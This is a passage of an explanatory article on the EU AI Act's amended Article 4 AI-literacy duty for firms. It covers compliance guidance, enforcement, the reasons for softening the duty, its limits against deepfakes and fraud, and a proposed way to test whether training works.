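| What firms must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| What staff must achieve | A "sufficient" level, which the article did not define | No specific level for any individual |
| What public bodies must do | Nothing under this article | The Commission and national governments must help firms, especially small ones, and the Commission must publish practical examples |

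Suppose an employer shows its staff a short video about AI and most of them learn nothing. Under the old wording, a regulator could have argued that their knowledge was insufficient and that the employer could have done more. The new wording gives the employer a better defence, because it does not require the employer to guarantee the result. The employer must still take some measure, as it had to under the old wording, and showing the video was one.

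The duty applies to firms of any size in any sector, including those whose staff only use a chatbot, and it extends to contractors who operate AI on a firm's behalf. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers about the original duty, states for example that a firm whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements should tell them about specific risks such as hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to make things up.

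### What counts as compliance

The AI Act does not prescribe a training course. *AI literacy*, guidance on the amended duty from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, tells organisations to give staff a general understanding of AI, consider whether they supply AI or only use it, take account of the risks of their particular systems, and keep up with new developments. Organisations need no certificate or AI officer, and the authorities will not routinely check their plans in advance. The European Commission had asked for something similar under the original duty, which did not require firms to test their employees either. The change in the law may therefore make less difference in practice than its wording suggests.

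For a company with an image generator, a serious programme might work like this:

1. List the people who develop, operate or use the generator, including contractors.
2. Work out what each group needs to know. Engineers might need to learn how users get round filters, and support staff how to handle a report of a sexual deepfake.
3. Train them, and record who attended and what the training covered.
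4. Check whether it worked, and update it as the generator or the risks change.

The steps follow the German guidance, but the examples about filters and deepfakes go further than the law requires. A company could probably comply with a more general course. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends keeping good records so that a firm can prove compliance at any time. Attendance records show that training took place, but not that anyone learned from it. Most employees in the Californian phishing trial ignored their lessons.

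National market surveillance authorities, not the European Commission's AI Office, enforce Article 4, and national law sets the penalties. In its guidance on the original duty, the Commission said that a penalty must be proportionate and might be more likely if there was proof that poor training had led to an incident. The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, though they may be able to sue under national law. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a lack of AI literacy can count as a failure in a firm's duty of care, particularly if it results in harm. This possible liability gives firms some reason to care whether the training works.

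The authorities could enforce the duty only from August 2026, a few days after the new wording took effect. The stricter duty was therefore in force for almost 18 months without any authority being able to penalise a firm for breaking it. Firms that acted on it in that period did so voluntarily or because they expected it to be enforced later.

### Why the EU softened the duty

To reduce paperwork, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace the literacy requirement on firms with measures to encourage literacy, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final law is a compromise that keeps a weaker duty on firms.

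In the introduction to the amendment, the European Union says that a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and added a burden, particularly for small ones. It adds that AI literacy should be a strategic priority for firms whether or not they face legal sanctions. The argument about burden has some force. A bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails had to decide what level of literacy was "sufficient" without a definition, and might well have paid a consultant for a course it did not need. Published examples could help such a business more than the threat of sanctions would.

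The argument about strategic priorities is less convincing. Firms have good commercial reasons to teach employees to use AI productively. They have less reason to pay for training about harm to outsiders, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads to the firm's image generator, unless they face legal consequences or public criticism for that harm.

The EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), opposed the original proposal. In a joint press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) recommended that firms keep a duty to ensure AI literacy, and said any new task for governments should complement it. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they thought literacy raises ethical and social awareness and helps people protect fundamental rights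 throughout the life of an AI system. The bodies got part of what they wanted, since firms still have a duty and governments now have one as well.

AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the result as a pragmatic adjustment. AI Campus offers AI courses, so it has an interest in a rule that sustains demand for them. None of these arguments is based on evidence that the old duty reduced misuse or that the new one will reduce it less.

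### Staff, but not the public

The duty in Article 4 of the AI Act covers only staff and others who work with AI on a firm's behalf, although the Act's definition of AI literacy mentions "affected persons" as well as firms. It does not require anyone to teach the public, so it does not directly help a pensioner who gets a call in a grandchild's cloned voice or a pupil who is thinking about making a fake nude of a classmate.

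Even at work, the duty is poorly suited to preventing fraud, because it concerns the AI that a firm supplies or uses, and fraudsters use their own. An accounts clerk who never uses AI may still get a video call from a deepfake of the finance director. A sensible employer would warn the clerk, but Article 4 does not clearly require it.

The duty also does little about firms whose business is misuse. A company that runs a nudify website could train its staff thoroughly in how its image model works and still sell sexual deepfakes, so the ban on such tools in the same amendment matters more for these firms. Article 4 is more likely to help at ordinary companies, where a trained employee might notice that a new feature can undress people in photos or that a pattern of requests is suspicious.

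No known study has measured whether Article 4 has reduced any kind of misuse. The AI Office has published more than 40 examples of literacy programmes, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. These could give other firms ideas, but the European Commission states that it has not necessarily endorsed or evaluated the published programmes.

Like the British repayment rule, the duty applied to every firm at once, which leaves no control group. A large software company could still run its own test by randomly assigning product teams to take the training now or a year later, then having outside testers try to misuse what each team releases. If fewer of these attempts succeeded against the trained teams' products, the training would have changed what people build. The company should also record which risks each team reported and which ones managers told it to ignore. Otherwise,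 a course that taught teams to spot risks could look like a failure because managers had overruled them.
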